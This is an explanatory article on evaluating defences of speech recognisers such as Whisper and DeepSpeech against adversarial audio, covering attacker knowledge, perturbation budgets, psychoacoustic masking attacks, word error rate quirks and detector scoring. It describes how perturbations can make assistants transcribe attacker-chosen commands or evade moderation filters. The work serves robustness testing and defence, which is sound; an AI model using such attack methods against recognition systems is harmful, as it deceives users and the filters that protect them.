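# Evaluating defences for speech recognition against white-box and transferred attacks

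## What a robustness claim for speech recognition says

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) models convert recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation programs, in-car controls and captioning services depend on them. Someone can make these models output the wrong words by deliberately altering a recording in ways that listeners barely notice, and ordinary accuracy tests miss this weakness. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they often describe the defended recogniser as "robust". The strength of that claim depends on several aspects of how the defence was tested.

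### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second of speech. Most recognisers first convert the list into a compact description of which frequencies are loud at each moment. Whisper, a family of open models from OpenAI that many attack studies use as their test case, does this for 30 seconds of audio at a time. The software measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. A neural network, the encoder, then turns these measurements into a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound in context.

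Recognisers differ in how they get from the vectors to text. Training data pair a clip with its transcript, but, as Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, nobody knows which letter belongs to which moment of the clip. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this by adding up all the possibilities. For every frame, meaning one short time step, the model outputs a probability for each character and for an extra symbol, the blank. Two rules reduce a string of frame symbols to text: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. With a dash for the blank, CC-A-TT and -C-A-T- both reduce to CAT, while AAB--B reduces to ABB, because the blanks keep the two Bs apart. The probability of a transcript $p$ for a recording $x$ is a sum over every string $\pi$ that reduces to it,

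$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Take a toy model with two frames and two symbols, A and the blank, and let A have a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second. The strings AA, A- and -A all reduce to "A", so its probability is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80, and the loss is about 0.22. To produce a transcript, the software can take the likeliest symbol in each frame and reduce the result (greedy decoding), or it can keep several candidate texts open and pick the best at the end (beam search).

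Whisper has a second network after the encoder, a decoder, which outputs one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. The probability of each token depends on the sound and on all the tokens before it. The loss, known as cross-entropy, adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities along the correct transcript $y$:

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x).$$

Such a model learns which words tend to follow others, but a CTC model does not, because its prediction for one frame ignores the letters it has output at other frames. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that CTC systems therefore often need a separate language model to reach competitive accuracy.

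The two designs also fail differently under attack. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CTC models, words near the disturbed sound mostly change, vanish or break into fragments. Whisper's decoder can get stuck in a loop or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one of the paper's examples, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitling credit followed by thanks for watching, and a reader of that transcript could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

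Both designs can be attacked because every step from the recording to the loss is differentiable. Training uses the derivatives of the loss to adjust the model's parameters. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and take the derivatives with respect to the recording instead. These derivatives show, for each of the recording's 16,000 numbers per second, whether a small increase or decrease makes the correct transcript less likely.

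### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a recording $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original recording and the perturbation $\delta$ is small enough that people still hear the original words, while the recogniser outputs different ones. An attack is untargeted if any wrong transcript will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) describes an everyday untargeted attack, in which an uploader garbles a platform's transcript so that its filter for hateful content finds nothing. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes a targeted attack, in which audio that sounds harmless to people in the room makes a home assistant unlock a door or carry out a bank transaction.

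The best-known early work studied targeted attacks, which try to make the recogniser output a transcript the attacker has chosen. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 clips and obtained every one, with a perturbation whose peak was on average 31 decibels (dB) below the peak of the speech. Each example took about an hour to make on a single graphics card, and the examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the perturbation beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies, which mask it for the human ear. They obtained the target sentence in all 1,000 attempts on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder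 recogniser. Listeners reported noise in 23% of these examples, compared with 19% of untouched clips and 66% of examples made by the 2018 method. The near-inaudible examples never worked in simulated rooms with echoes. A version that Qin and colleagues optimised for echoes succeeded about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of those clips.

Both teams thought untargeted attacks hardly worth studying because a misspelt word does little for an attacker. That reasoning is weaker now, because current models' wrong transcripts go far beyond misspellings. Nafez and colleagues list several reasons someone might garble a transcript, including to evade moderation, keyword search, audit logs and compliance monitoring. They also point out that a recogniser that kept the correct transcript under every permitted change could not output an attacker's sentence either. Their own defence does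 not guarantee this, and they did not test it against targeted attacks.

In speech recognition, "robust" had other meanings before it meant resistant to attack, and it still has them. In the title of the Whisper paper, it refers to accuracy on kinds of recordings that the training set did not specifically target. Olivier and Raj separate three senses: accuracy on unfamiliar data, accuracy under random noise, and accuracy under a perturbation designed to cause errors. They compared Whisper's small multilingual model with a somewhat smaller one from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained only on LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks. They measured the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Whisper's huge and varied training set made it much more robust to noise than the SpeechBrain model, but hardly more robust to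 attack. With white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper had a WER of 52.0% and the SpeechBrain model 89.1%. With an adversarial perturbation 35 dB quieter than the speech, the figures were 75.4% and 75.9%.

### Defences, and what the attacker knows

Most defences belong to one of four kinds. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct transcripts to the training data, so that the model learns to transcribe them correctly. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* that it can fail against attacks absent from the training. Preprocessing alters the audio before it reaches the recogniser, to try to destroy the perturbation. Methods include MP3 compression, denoising, and vocoders, which are networks that rebuild a waveform from a compressed description of it.

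A detector flags suspicious input without trying to repair the transcript. It can do this by running several different versions of a recogniser and comparing their outputs, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Randomised inference adds fresh random noise to every input, since a finely tuned perturbation may stop working once noise is added. The noise also increases errors on ordinary speech. When Olivier and Raj tried randomised inference on Whisper's base model, WER under attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, while clean WER, the rate on unaltered audio, rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

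How well any of these works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The attacker who knows least has only some other public recogniser, so they compute the perturbation on that and play the result to the real system, hoping it works there too. This is a transfer attack, and the model used to compute the perturbation is the surrogate. Researchers have disagreed about whether transfer attacks work between separately trained recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues found that they almost always failed, but Chen and colleagues got examples from DeepSpeech to work on a commercial Microsoft service.

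The attacker has a greater advantage if the surrogate is the model the system's owner started from. Many organisations fine-tune a public model such as Whisper, that is, train it further on their own recordings, and anyone can still download the original. An attacker who also knows the defence procedure can apply it to the same public model with other recordings, which produces a close imitation of the private system. An attacker who has all the parameters doesn't need an imitation and can compute gradients on the defended system itself, which is a white-box attack.

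In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered recordings to the live system and uses its outputs to choose the next alteration. This requires no gradients, but it gives the system's owner a chance to notice or limit the traffic. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends the system only the finished audio.

### The six parts of a claim

A complete robustness claim specifies the defended system, the attacker's knowledge and goal, the perturbation budget (the limit on how far the attacker may change the audio), the score, and the data. If any of these is missing, "robust" has no definite meaning, because varying it can change the result by tens of percentage points.

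A robustness claim starts with the system because a defence that works on one recogniser may not work on another. Żelasko and colleagues put the same vocoder in front of DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, and a Transformer encoder-decoder from the Espresso toolkit. When they also trained both recognisers on speech with random noise, DeepSpeech 2's WER under a weak gradient attack rose from 16.0% to 31.4%, while Espresso's stayed at about 6%. The description of the system should also include decoder settings. Carlini and Wagner made a quieter set of examples that reliably produced the target text under greedy decoding but often missed the exact wording under beam search.

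The same experiment can show a defence succeeding or failing, depending on the attacker's goal. When the attacker ignored the vocoder, DeepSpeech 2's transcripts of the defended audio were far from the attacker's target sentences, but their WER against the words actually spoken was 48.0%, compared with 14.1% on clean speech. The owner of a voice-controlled lock might accept that result, but a captioning service could not.

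A robustness claim depends on how large a change the attacker may make and what kind. When Żelasko and colleagues ran their iterative attack on the undefended Espresso model, the WER was 7.9% with each sample changed by at most 0.001, 22.6% at 0.01 and 97.3% at 0.1. A claim based on a waveform limit also doesn't cover other kinds of change. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) compares attacks on Whisper's small model. One waveform attack raised the undefended model's WER to 99.52% on LibriSpeech, but the WER of adversarially trained versions under that attack was close to the clean level. An attack that altered the speech features and rebuilt the audio with a vocoder kept error rates high on the defended models.

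The same transcripts can look excellent or mediocre depending on the score used. On clean speech, the Lingvo recogniser in the study by Qin and colleagues had a WER of 4.47% but got only 58.6% of sentences entirely right. Results also depend on the data. Nafez and colleagues defended Whisper-Medium in the same way for three languages, and under the same kind of attack its WER was 21.7% in Portuguese, 24.2% in Polish and 36.5% in Arabic. Much of the gap was there before any attack, since clean WER in Arabic was already 26.2%. Attacks are slow to compute, so test sets can also be small. Olivier and Raj tested their targeted attack on just 17 recordings.

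Now take a claim of the usual loose sort: "TransferBreaker makes Whisper robust to adversarial attacks." TransferBreaker is the defence that Nafez and colleagues propose, a form of adversarial training for recognisers that an organisation fine-tunes from a public model. With all six parts in place, and their figures for Polish, the claim becomes:

> Whisper-Medium was fine-tuned with TransferBreaker on about 30 hours of Polish from Common Voice 24, Mozilla's crowdsourced speech corpus. On about four hours of test speech from the same corpus, its word error rate (WER) is 24.2% under attack and 12.0% on clean audio. The attacker has the public Whisper-Medium model, never queries the fine-tuned one, counts any wrong transcript as a success, and must keep the perturbation at least 27 dB quieter than the speech.

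That is still a substantial achievement. Without a defence, the fine-tuned model has a WER of 86.7% under the same attack, and 9.6% on clean speech. But the longer wording invites a question that the short one hides, namely what happens when the attacker knows more. Nafez and colleagues measured this too, with the defended system, goal, budget, score and test data unchanged:

| What the attacker has | WER, Polish (%) |
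|---|---|
| The public base model | 24.2 |
| The base model and the defence procedure | 44.1 |
| The same, plus the system's own training data | 48.6 |
| All parameters of the defended system | 57.5 |

WER rises most when the attacker learns the defence procedure, and that knowledge is easy to get. The attacker in this test read the method and trained an imitation on public audiobook recordings, without access to the private system or its data. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, so a difference of about a point between two defences would mean little, but a rise of twenty points is unlikely to be due to chance. The 57.5% comes from only one attack algorithm. A stronger one could raise it without any change to the six parts, so a WER under attack is a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do within the budget.

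## Word error rate and the other scores

Most evaluations of attacked recognisers report word error rate (WER). It is easy to calculate, but under attack it has quirks that seldom matter on ordinary speech, and two laboratories can get very different figures from the same transcripts.

### Counting the errors

Scoring software lines up the recogniser's transcript with the reference, which is the correct text, using as few edits as possible. An edit is a substitution ($S$, a wrong word), a deletion ($D$, a missing word) or an insertion ($I$, an extra word). With $N$ words in the reference,

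$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose someone says "do not unlock the front door" and the recogniser outputs "do unlock the front doors now":

| Reference | do | not | unlock | the | front | door | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | do | | unlock | the | front | doors | now |
| Error | | D | | | | S | I |

Three errors in six words make a WER of 50%. The software could also treat "doors" as the extra word and "now" as a wrong version of "door", which gives the same total. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) breaks such ties by choosing the alignment with more correct words and, if the tie remains, the one with fewer wrong characters. In some sentences, the choice between tied alignments also changes the split between the three kinds of error, so published counts of insertions or deletions depend slightly on the software.

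The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words. Here the recogniser dropped "not" with its space and added "s now", which makes nine edits against 28 characters, or 32%. Mandarin has no spaces between words, so *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, treats each Chinese character as one unit when scoring it.

The sentence error rate (SER) is the share of utterances with at least one error. It is usually far higher than the WER. If every word had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of 20-word sentences would contain a mistake. SER is a poor score for untargeted attacks, because an utterance with one misspelt word counts the same as one transcribed entirely wrong.

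### Rates above 100%

The reference contains $S + D + C$ words, where $C$ is the number of correct words, so WER exceeds 100% exactly when insertions outnumber correct words, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) points out. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, because every word is a deletion. Carlini and Wagner produced such transcripts with a perturbation that made DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. By WER, that attack is weaker than one that makes a recogniser repeat a phrase, though neither transcript contains a usable word.

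They also made clips of classical music come out as sentences. The correct transcript of music without words is empty, so $N$ is zero and WER is undefined. For such recordings, *AURA* (2026), a paper on text that speech models make up, reports the share that produce any text. It gives this share before and after a clean-up program has run, since a stray full stop in the raw output would count as invented speech.

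Very high WERs can reverse the ranking of attacks. Żelasko and colleagues trained a version of their Espresso recogniser without label smoothing, a common training technique, and attacked it in two ways with the same large limit on the perturbation. Taking a single step along the gradient gave a WER of 485.7%, while taking repeated smaller steps, normally the stronger attack, gave 131.0%. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed the number of words spoken, so at least 385.7 points of the higher figure must be insertions. Both sets of transcripts were probably useless, so the higher WER doesn't show that the single step did more damage.

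### One looping transcript in a test set

The results for the utterances in a test set can be combined in more than one way. For example, a test set might contain only two utterances. The first has 5 words and is transcribed as 40 wrong words, which count as five substitutions and 35 insertions, so its word error rate is 800%. The second has 45 words and is transcribed with nine errors, so its rate is 20%.

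| Method | Calculation | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (40 + 9) / (5 + 45) | 98% |
| Mean over utterances | (800% + 20%) / 2 | 410% |
| Mean, each utterance capped at 100% | (100% + 20%) / 2 | 60% |

The pooled rate is the number of edits needed per hundred words spoken across the whole set, so it suits someone who has to pay for corrections. *Beyond WER* (2026) uses it in a test of software that writes up medical consultations. The plain mean is the expected error rate of a recording picked at random, with short clips weighing as much as long ones. Here the loop supplies 400 of the mean's 410 points. The capped mean estimates how much of a typical recording the attack has destroyed, assuming that more nonsense does no further harm once a transcript is worthless.

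All three are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the 98% could think both transcripts are ruined, when most of the longer one is right. If a paper reports both the pooled and the capped rate, readers can see whether a few loops caused the result.

Sedukhin and Kostin found the same problem with ordinary speech. Whisper sometimes repeats a word or phrase until it reaches its length limit, and on a small test set a single case can make one version of a model look much worse than another. Their software counts any run of more than four insertions as four. If the 35 extra words in the example form a single run, the short utterance has nine errors instead of 40, and the pooled WER falls from 98% to 36%. They admit that this is too lenient when the extra words are not a repetition, since a long invented passage misleads a reader more than repeated words do.

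Another option is to leave WER unchanged and count long runs of insertions separately. *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) reports the insertions in runs of ten or more as a share of the words in the reference. In the two-utterance example, that would be 35 out of 50, or 70%. Manual checks confirmed that nearly all such runs were invented text, but the method misses short inventions.

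### Recognisers that fail differently

Because Whisper's decoder can loop or invent text under attack, its transcripts can grow far longer than what was said. CTC models mostly replace, drop or break up words, and Nafez and colleagues add that the number of frames in the recording limits the length of a CTC transcript.

The highest WER in their main results, 171.0%, comes from MMS-1B, a multilingual CTC model, on Portuguese, so Whisper is not the only model to go far above 100%. MMS-1B scores this high because it breaks words into fragments. In a Polish example, a CTC model turned the word *zbiory* into *z biory*, which counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion, although the only wrong character is a space. CER is much less sensitive to this. Under attack in Portuguese, Whisper-Medium's WER was 147.9%, 23 points lower than MMS-1B's, but its CER was about two points higher, at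 86.7% against 84.9%.

WER does not distinguish Whisper's most deceptive failures from obvious ones. When Whisper replaced the ten-word sentence about a late train with a subtitling credit and thanks for watching, its output had seven words, all wrong. Those seven substitutions and three deletions give a WER of 100%, the same as for an empty transcript, which a reader would notice at once. Nafez and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to insertions, but their example contains none.

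Some researchers therefore count invented text directly. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the reference and label it as a hallucination, another kind of error or correct. The hallucination error rate is the share of recordings labelled as hallucinations. On a set of conversational speech, a wav2vec 2.0 model, which has no text decoder, had a WER of 43.4% and a hallucination error rate of 6.2%. The large version of SeamlessM4T, an encoder-decoder, had a similar WER of 44.0% but a hallucination error rate of 23.5%.

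On adversarial recordings, by contrast, the wav2vec 2.0 model had a hallucination rate of 96.5% and a WER of 100.1%, and Whisper large-v3 had a hallucination rate of 49.8% and a WER of 33.3%. The 96.5% rate is hard to reconcile with the local, fragmentary errors that Nafez and colleagues describe. Perhaps the language model labelled any unreadable transcript as a hallucination. The labels are uncertain in any case, because human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time and with GPT-4o mini 60% of the time.

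WER is thus a weak basis for saying that one architecture resists attack better than another. It is safer for comparing the same recogniser with and without a defence, but even then, a defence that only stopped the decoder from looping could lower WER from 150% to 100% without recovering any words.

### The speaker's words and the attacker's words

For targeted attacks, Żelasko and colleagues report WER against two texts. A high WER against the true transcript means that the attack did damage, and a low WER against the attacker's target means that the attacker got the sentence they wanted. Their results for DeepSpeech 2, again defended by the vocoder combined with training on noisy speech, show why a test needs both measures.

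| Defence and attack | WER against true transcript (%) | WER against target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| Defence, attacker ignores the vocoder | 37.2 | 102.4 |
| Defence, attacker computes gradients through the vocoder | 97.6 | 93.0 |

In the last row, hardly any of the speaker's words are transcribed correctly. The defence still works there if it is judged only by whether the attacker gets the target transcript, and Żelasko and colleagues call the vocoder a useful countermeasure on that basis.

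A high target WER can also mean that the attack was weak. With the two faster gradient attacks, the target WER stayed close to 100% for every system, including the undefended ones. The 5.1% in the first row shows that the attack works when there is no defence, which makes the other two target figures meaningful.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as reaching the target. Carlini and Wagner accepted only a transcript that matched the target character for character. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, report both the share of exact matches and the target WER. Against one encoder-decoder model, 66% of their attacks produced an exact match, and the target WER was 17.0%. If the sentences were of similar length, the third that failed had a target WER of about 50%, so even those attacks put roughly half of the attacker's words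 into the transcript.

The choice of score can decide whether a defence looks strong. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran a CTC recogniser at a lower numerical precision than the attacker had assumed. As a result, 83% of the target sentences no longer came out exactly, yet the target WER was only 25.7%. For a voice assistant, the best test is to count how many of the attacker's commands it carries out, because "unlock the front door please" would probably open the door even though it does not exactly match "unlock the front door".

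### Spelling conventions and meaning

Some of the errors counted in a WER are differences in formatting rather than misrecognised words. If the reference is "turn left at twenty three" and the transcript is "Turn left at 23.", a literal comparison finds three errors in five words, from the capital letter, the numeral and a missing word. Removing capitals and punctuation leaves two errors, and also writing numbers the same way in both texts leaves none.

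Text normalisation means applying such rules to both texts before scoring. Many researchers use the English normaliser that comes with Whisper. Others want to count formatting errors, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* also reports a rate that counts each wrong capital or missing comma as an error. Either practice is fine, but figures from the two are not comparable.

Normalisation rules don't catch everything. Atwany and colleagues applied a basic English normaliser, and Whisper large-v3 still had a WER of 65.3% on air traffic control speech. They call the WERs on that set artificially high, because the references spell out numbers digit by digit and models often write "23" for "two three". Sedukhin and Kostin add that normalisation typically fails on repeated phrases and on word endings that nobody can hear clearly. They instead let annotators list several acceptable versions of a passage, and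 the software counts any of them as correct.

They also used these labels to score a model during fine-tuning, and the scores moved differently from those based on ordinary normalised references. Sedukhin and Kostin conclude that a model partly learns the transcription conventions of its training corpus, which creates an illusion of better recognition. A defence that involves fine-tuning may therefore improve a model's score by a few points just by teaching it one corpus's conventions. An undefended model fine-tuned on the same recordings is a fairer comparison than the original public model.

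WER also gives every word the same weight. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of the name "Patrick", which counts as one error whether it is transcribed as "Patricia" or "playing". Similarly, in "do not unlock the front door", omitting "not" counts the same as transcribing "door" as "doors". An attacker can exploit this, since deleting "not" from a 45-word statement can reverse its meaning but adds only 2.2 points to its WER.

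It makes sense to count dangerous errors separately. For medical conversations, *Beyond WER* measures the share of dialogues in which a finding changes between present and absent, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". According to work reviewed in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026), the choice of score can also change which system ranks best. That work concerns ordinary recognition, but nothing suggests that rankings of defences would be more stable.

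### Detectors and rejected recordings

A detector gives each recording a suspicion score, and the system rejects recordings above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean recordings it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial recordings it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean recordings score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two adversarial ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The adversarial recording has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives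 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) detects attacks from signs of uncertainty in the recogniser's output probabilities. It reports an average AUROC of 0.99 for telling targeted adversarial examples from clean speech, and 0.97 for telling them from noisy speech.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector. One detector might score 90% of attacks above every clean recording and the other 10% below every clean recording. Another might score every attack above 90% of the clean recordings but below the remaining 10%. Both would have an AUROC of 0.90. If the owner tolerates false alarms on only 1% of clean recordings, the first detector would catch 90% of attacks and the second would catch none.

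A test should also report the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, with the threshold fixed in advance. *MDD* (2025), which concerns systems that verify a speaker's identity, shows how to set the threshold without any adversarial examples. The tester scores a set of clean recordings and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the share scoring above it within the permitted false-alarm rate. With 1,000 clean recordings and a permitted rate of 1%, at most ten may score above the threshold.

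*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) instead chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on data that were half adversarial, but attacks are likely to be rare in use. If a service receives a million recordings a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector that catches 99 of the attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate also rejects about 10,000 harmless recordings, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

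Rejection also complicates the WER, because a low WER on accepted recordings doesn't show that a defence works if the system rejects nearly everything. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in text classifiers, counts the attacks that both succeed and get past the detector, and compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate on clean inputs. This method would also work for speech. If a speech detector rejects 80 of 100 attacked recordings and the attacker's sentence appears in the transcripts of 15 of the other 20, the attack's success rate is 15%, not 75%.

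That count suits targeted attacks, in which a rejected recording is a failure for the attacker. But an untargeted attacker who wants a speech left out of the captions succeeds if the system rejects it. Scoring untargeted attacks consistently means treating every rejected recording, attacked or clean, as an empty transcript with a WER of 100%. A recogniser with a clean WER of 5% would then score about 6% if it wrongly rejected one clean recording in a hundred.

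## How much the attacker may change the audio

Enough noise ruins any transcript, so a WER under attack means little unless the reader also knows the perturbation budget. Researchers state budgets in several units, and two papers that both quote about 30 decibels may allow very different amounts of noise.

### Units for the limit

Software usually stores each audio sample as a number between −1 and 1. The simplest budget caps the change to any single sample, a quantity known as the L-infinity norm of the perturbation:

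$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some papers store samples as 16-bit integers, with magnitudes up to 32,768, so a limit of 100 equals about 0.003 on a scale from -1 to 1. The limit applies to the largest change in any single sample, so a click one sample long counts as much as a hiss of the same peak amplitude that fills the whole recording.

The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t \delta_t^2}$, reflects total energy instead. It grows with the length of the recording: ten seconds of hiss have an L2 norm about 3.2 times that of one second. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) removes this dependence by comparing the perturbation with the speech. If $P$ is the mean of the squared samples,

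$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. For the same speech, raising the SNR by 20 dB makes the perturbation's amplitude ten times smaller, and raising it by 6 dB roughly halves it.

Speech contains pauses, and steady noise is easiest to hear in them. Segmental SNR takes account of this by computing the ratio for each short segment and then averaging the decibels. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, use segments of 16 milliseconds. With $K$ segments,

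$$\text{SNR}_{\text{seg}} = \frac{10}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{t \in k} x_t^2}{\sum_{t \in k} \delta_t^2}.$$

Suppose a steady hiss is 30 dB quieter than the speech in the first half of a clip and 10 dB louder than the near-silence in the second half. The ordinary SNR is 27 dB, because the first half supplies almost all the signal energy, but the segmental SNR is only 10 dB.

Carlini and Wagner compared the peaks of the two signals:

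$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_t |\delta_t|}{\max_t |x_t|}.$$

This figure is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech. Their average was −31 dB, but the 95% interval was −15 to −45 dB, a factor of about 30 in amplitude. They admitted that the measure may be imperfect. One weakness is that a single loud syllable makes the noise look smaller throughout the clip.

### Converting one limit into another

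Take a recording with a peak of 1.0 and a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1, the RMS level being the square root of $P$. Nafez and colleagues require an SNR of at least 27 dB and enforce it with a cap on each sample. For this recording the cap is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{10^{27/10}}} = \frac{0.1}{22.4} \approx 0.0045.$$

A perturbation that moves every sample up or down by the full 0.0045 has an SNR of exactly 27 dB and is at −47 dB on the peak-based scale. The 20 dB difference is the ratio of the recording's peak to its RMS level.

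On this recording, a peak-based figure of −31 dB means changes of up to 0.028. If the perturbation stays near its peak throughout, its SNR is about 11 dB. The perturbation behind the "31 dB" of 2018 could therefore be six times as large as the one behind the "27 dB" of 2026, although comparing the two figures would make the older attack seem quieter.

The cap that Nafez and colleagues use is also stricter than an SNR limit alone. An attacker limited only by SNR could put all the perturbation's energy into 1% of the samples and change each of those by 0.045.

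Many evaluations apply the same cap to every recording, so the SNR it allows depends on how loud the speech is. The table gives the SNR when the attacker changes every sample by the full amount allowed.

| Cap on each sample | SNR at RMS level 0.1 (dB) | SNR at RMS level 0.02 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40 | 26 |
| 0.005 | 26 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 14 | 0 |

At 0 dB, the noise is as strong as the speech. Scaling all recordings to the same peak reduces these differences but does not remove them, because two clips with equal peaks can have very different RMS levels. A paper that uses a fixed cap should therefore also report the SNRs its attack produced. None of these limits suits an attack that changes the speech features and rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, because the new waveform can differ from the old one almost everywhere and still sound similar.

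### Hiding noise behind speech

*SirenAttack* (2019) cites a music-industry rule that noise is imperceptible only at an SNR of 20 dB or more, but argues that an attack need not meet this threshold if people can still understand the audio. No single SNR can mark the point where noise becomes audible, because audibility depends on when the noise occurs and at which frequencies. In listening tests for *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, ratings of clips with added noise improved steadily as the noise got quieter, but with other kinds of added sound, clips at 10 to 15 dB could get better ratings than clips at 15 to 20 dB.

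Masking models estimate which sounds people will not hear. As Eisenhofer and colleagues explain, each frequency has a threshold below which people cannot hear it even in a silent room, and this threshold is highest for very low and very high tones. A loud tone raises the threshold for nearby frequencies. It also hides quieter sounds for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, more weakly, just before it starts.

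Qin and colleagues turned the first two effects into a calculation. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and measured the power at each frequency $k$ in decibels, on a scale that puts the loudest component at 96. They then picked out the maskers, which are local peaks that rise above the threshold in quiet and are the strongest sound in their immediate neighbourhood. Each masker raises the threshold around it along a curve with two slopes, and combining all the curves with the threshold in quiet gives an overall masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level on the same scale, the attack pays a penalty wherever it rises above the threshold:

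$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor} \max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\},$$

where $N$ is the window length. The attack first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, using an ordinary cap on each sample. It then drops the cap and minimises the recogniser's loss plus a weighted $\ell_\theta$. Every 20 steps, the weight goes up if the attack still works, and every 50 steps it goes down if the attack has failed.

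A penalty discourages audible noise without forbidding it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) made the masking threshold a hard limit in attacks on noise-removal software. After each step, the attack cut any frequency component above the threshold back to it. The researchers also lowered the threshold by 12 dB, which reduces the permitted amplitude to a quarter, because listeners in earlier studies had still noticed perturbations that were meant to be masked.

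*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a test in which 25 listeners called 36% of its masked examples clean, compared with 82% of the originals and 14% of unmasked adversarial examples. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a perturbation is inaudible just because the attack used a masking model.

### Scores that stand in for listeners

Listening tests are slow, so many papers report automatic scores instead. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares the altered audio with the original and estimates how much worse it sounds, on a scale that ends at about 4.5. STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) also compares the altered audio with the original, but estimates how well people can understand the words, with scores from 0 to 1.

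Nafez and colleagues report a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0 for their attacks at 27 dB. They attribute the weaker PESQ score mainly to a faint hiss between words. STOI can be close to 1 even when the noise is obvious, so a high STOI supports the claim that people can still follow the speech, but not that they hear nothing odd. For example, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, added random noise of up to 0.02 to each sample and obtained a STOI of 0.962 with a PESQ of just 1.63.

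PESQ is more sensitive to added noise, but there is no agreed score at which a perturbation becomes inaudible. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) used PESQ and SNR alongside the two norms, and acknowledged that it was not known how closely any of these measures matches what people hear in adversarial audio.

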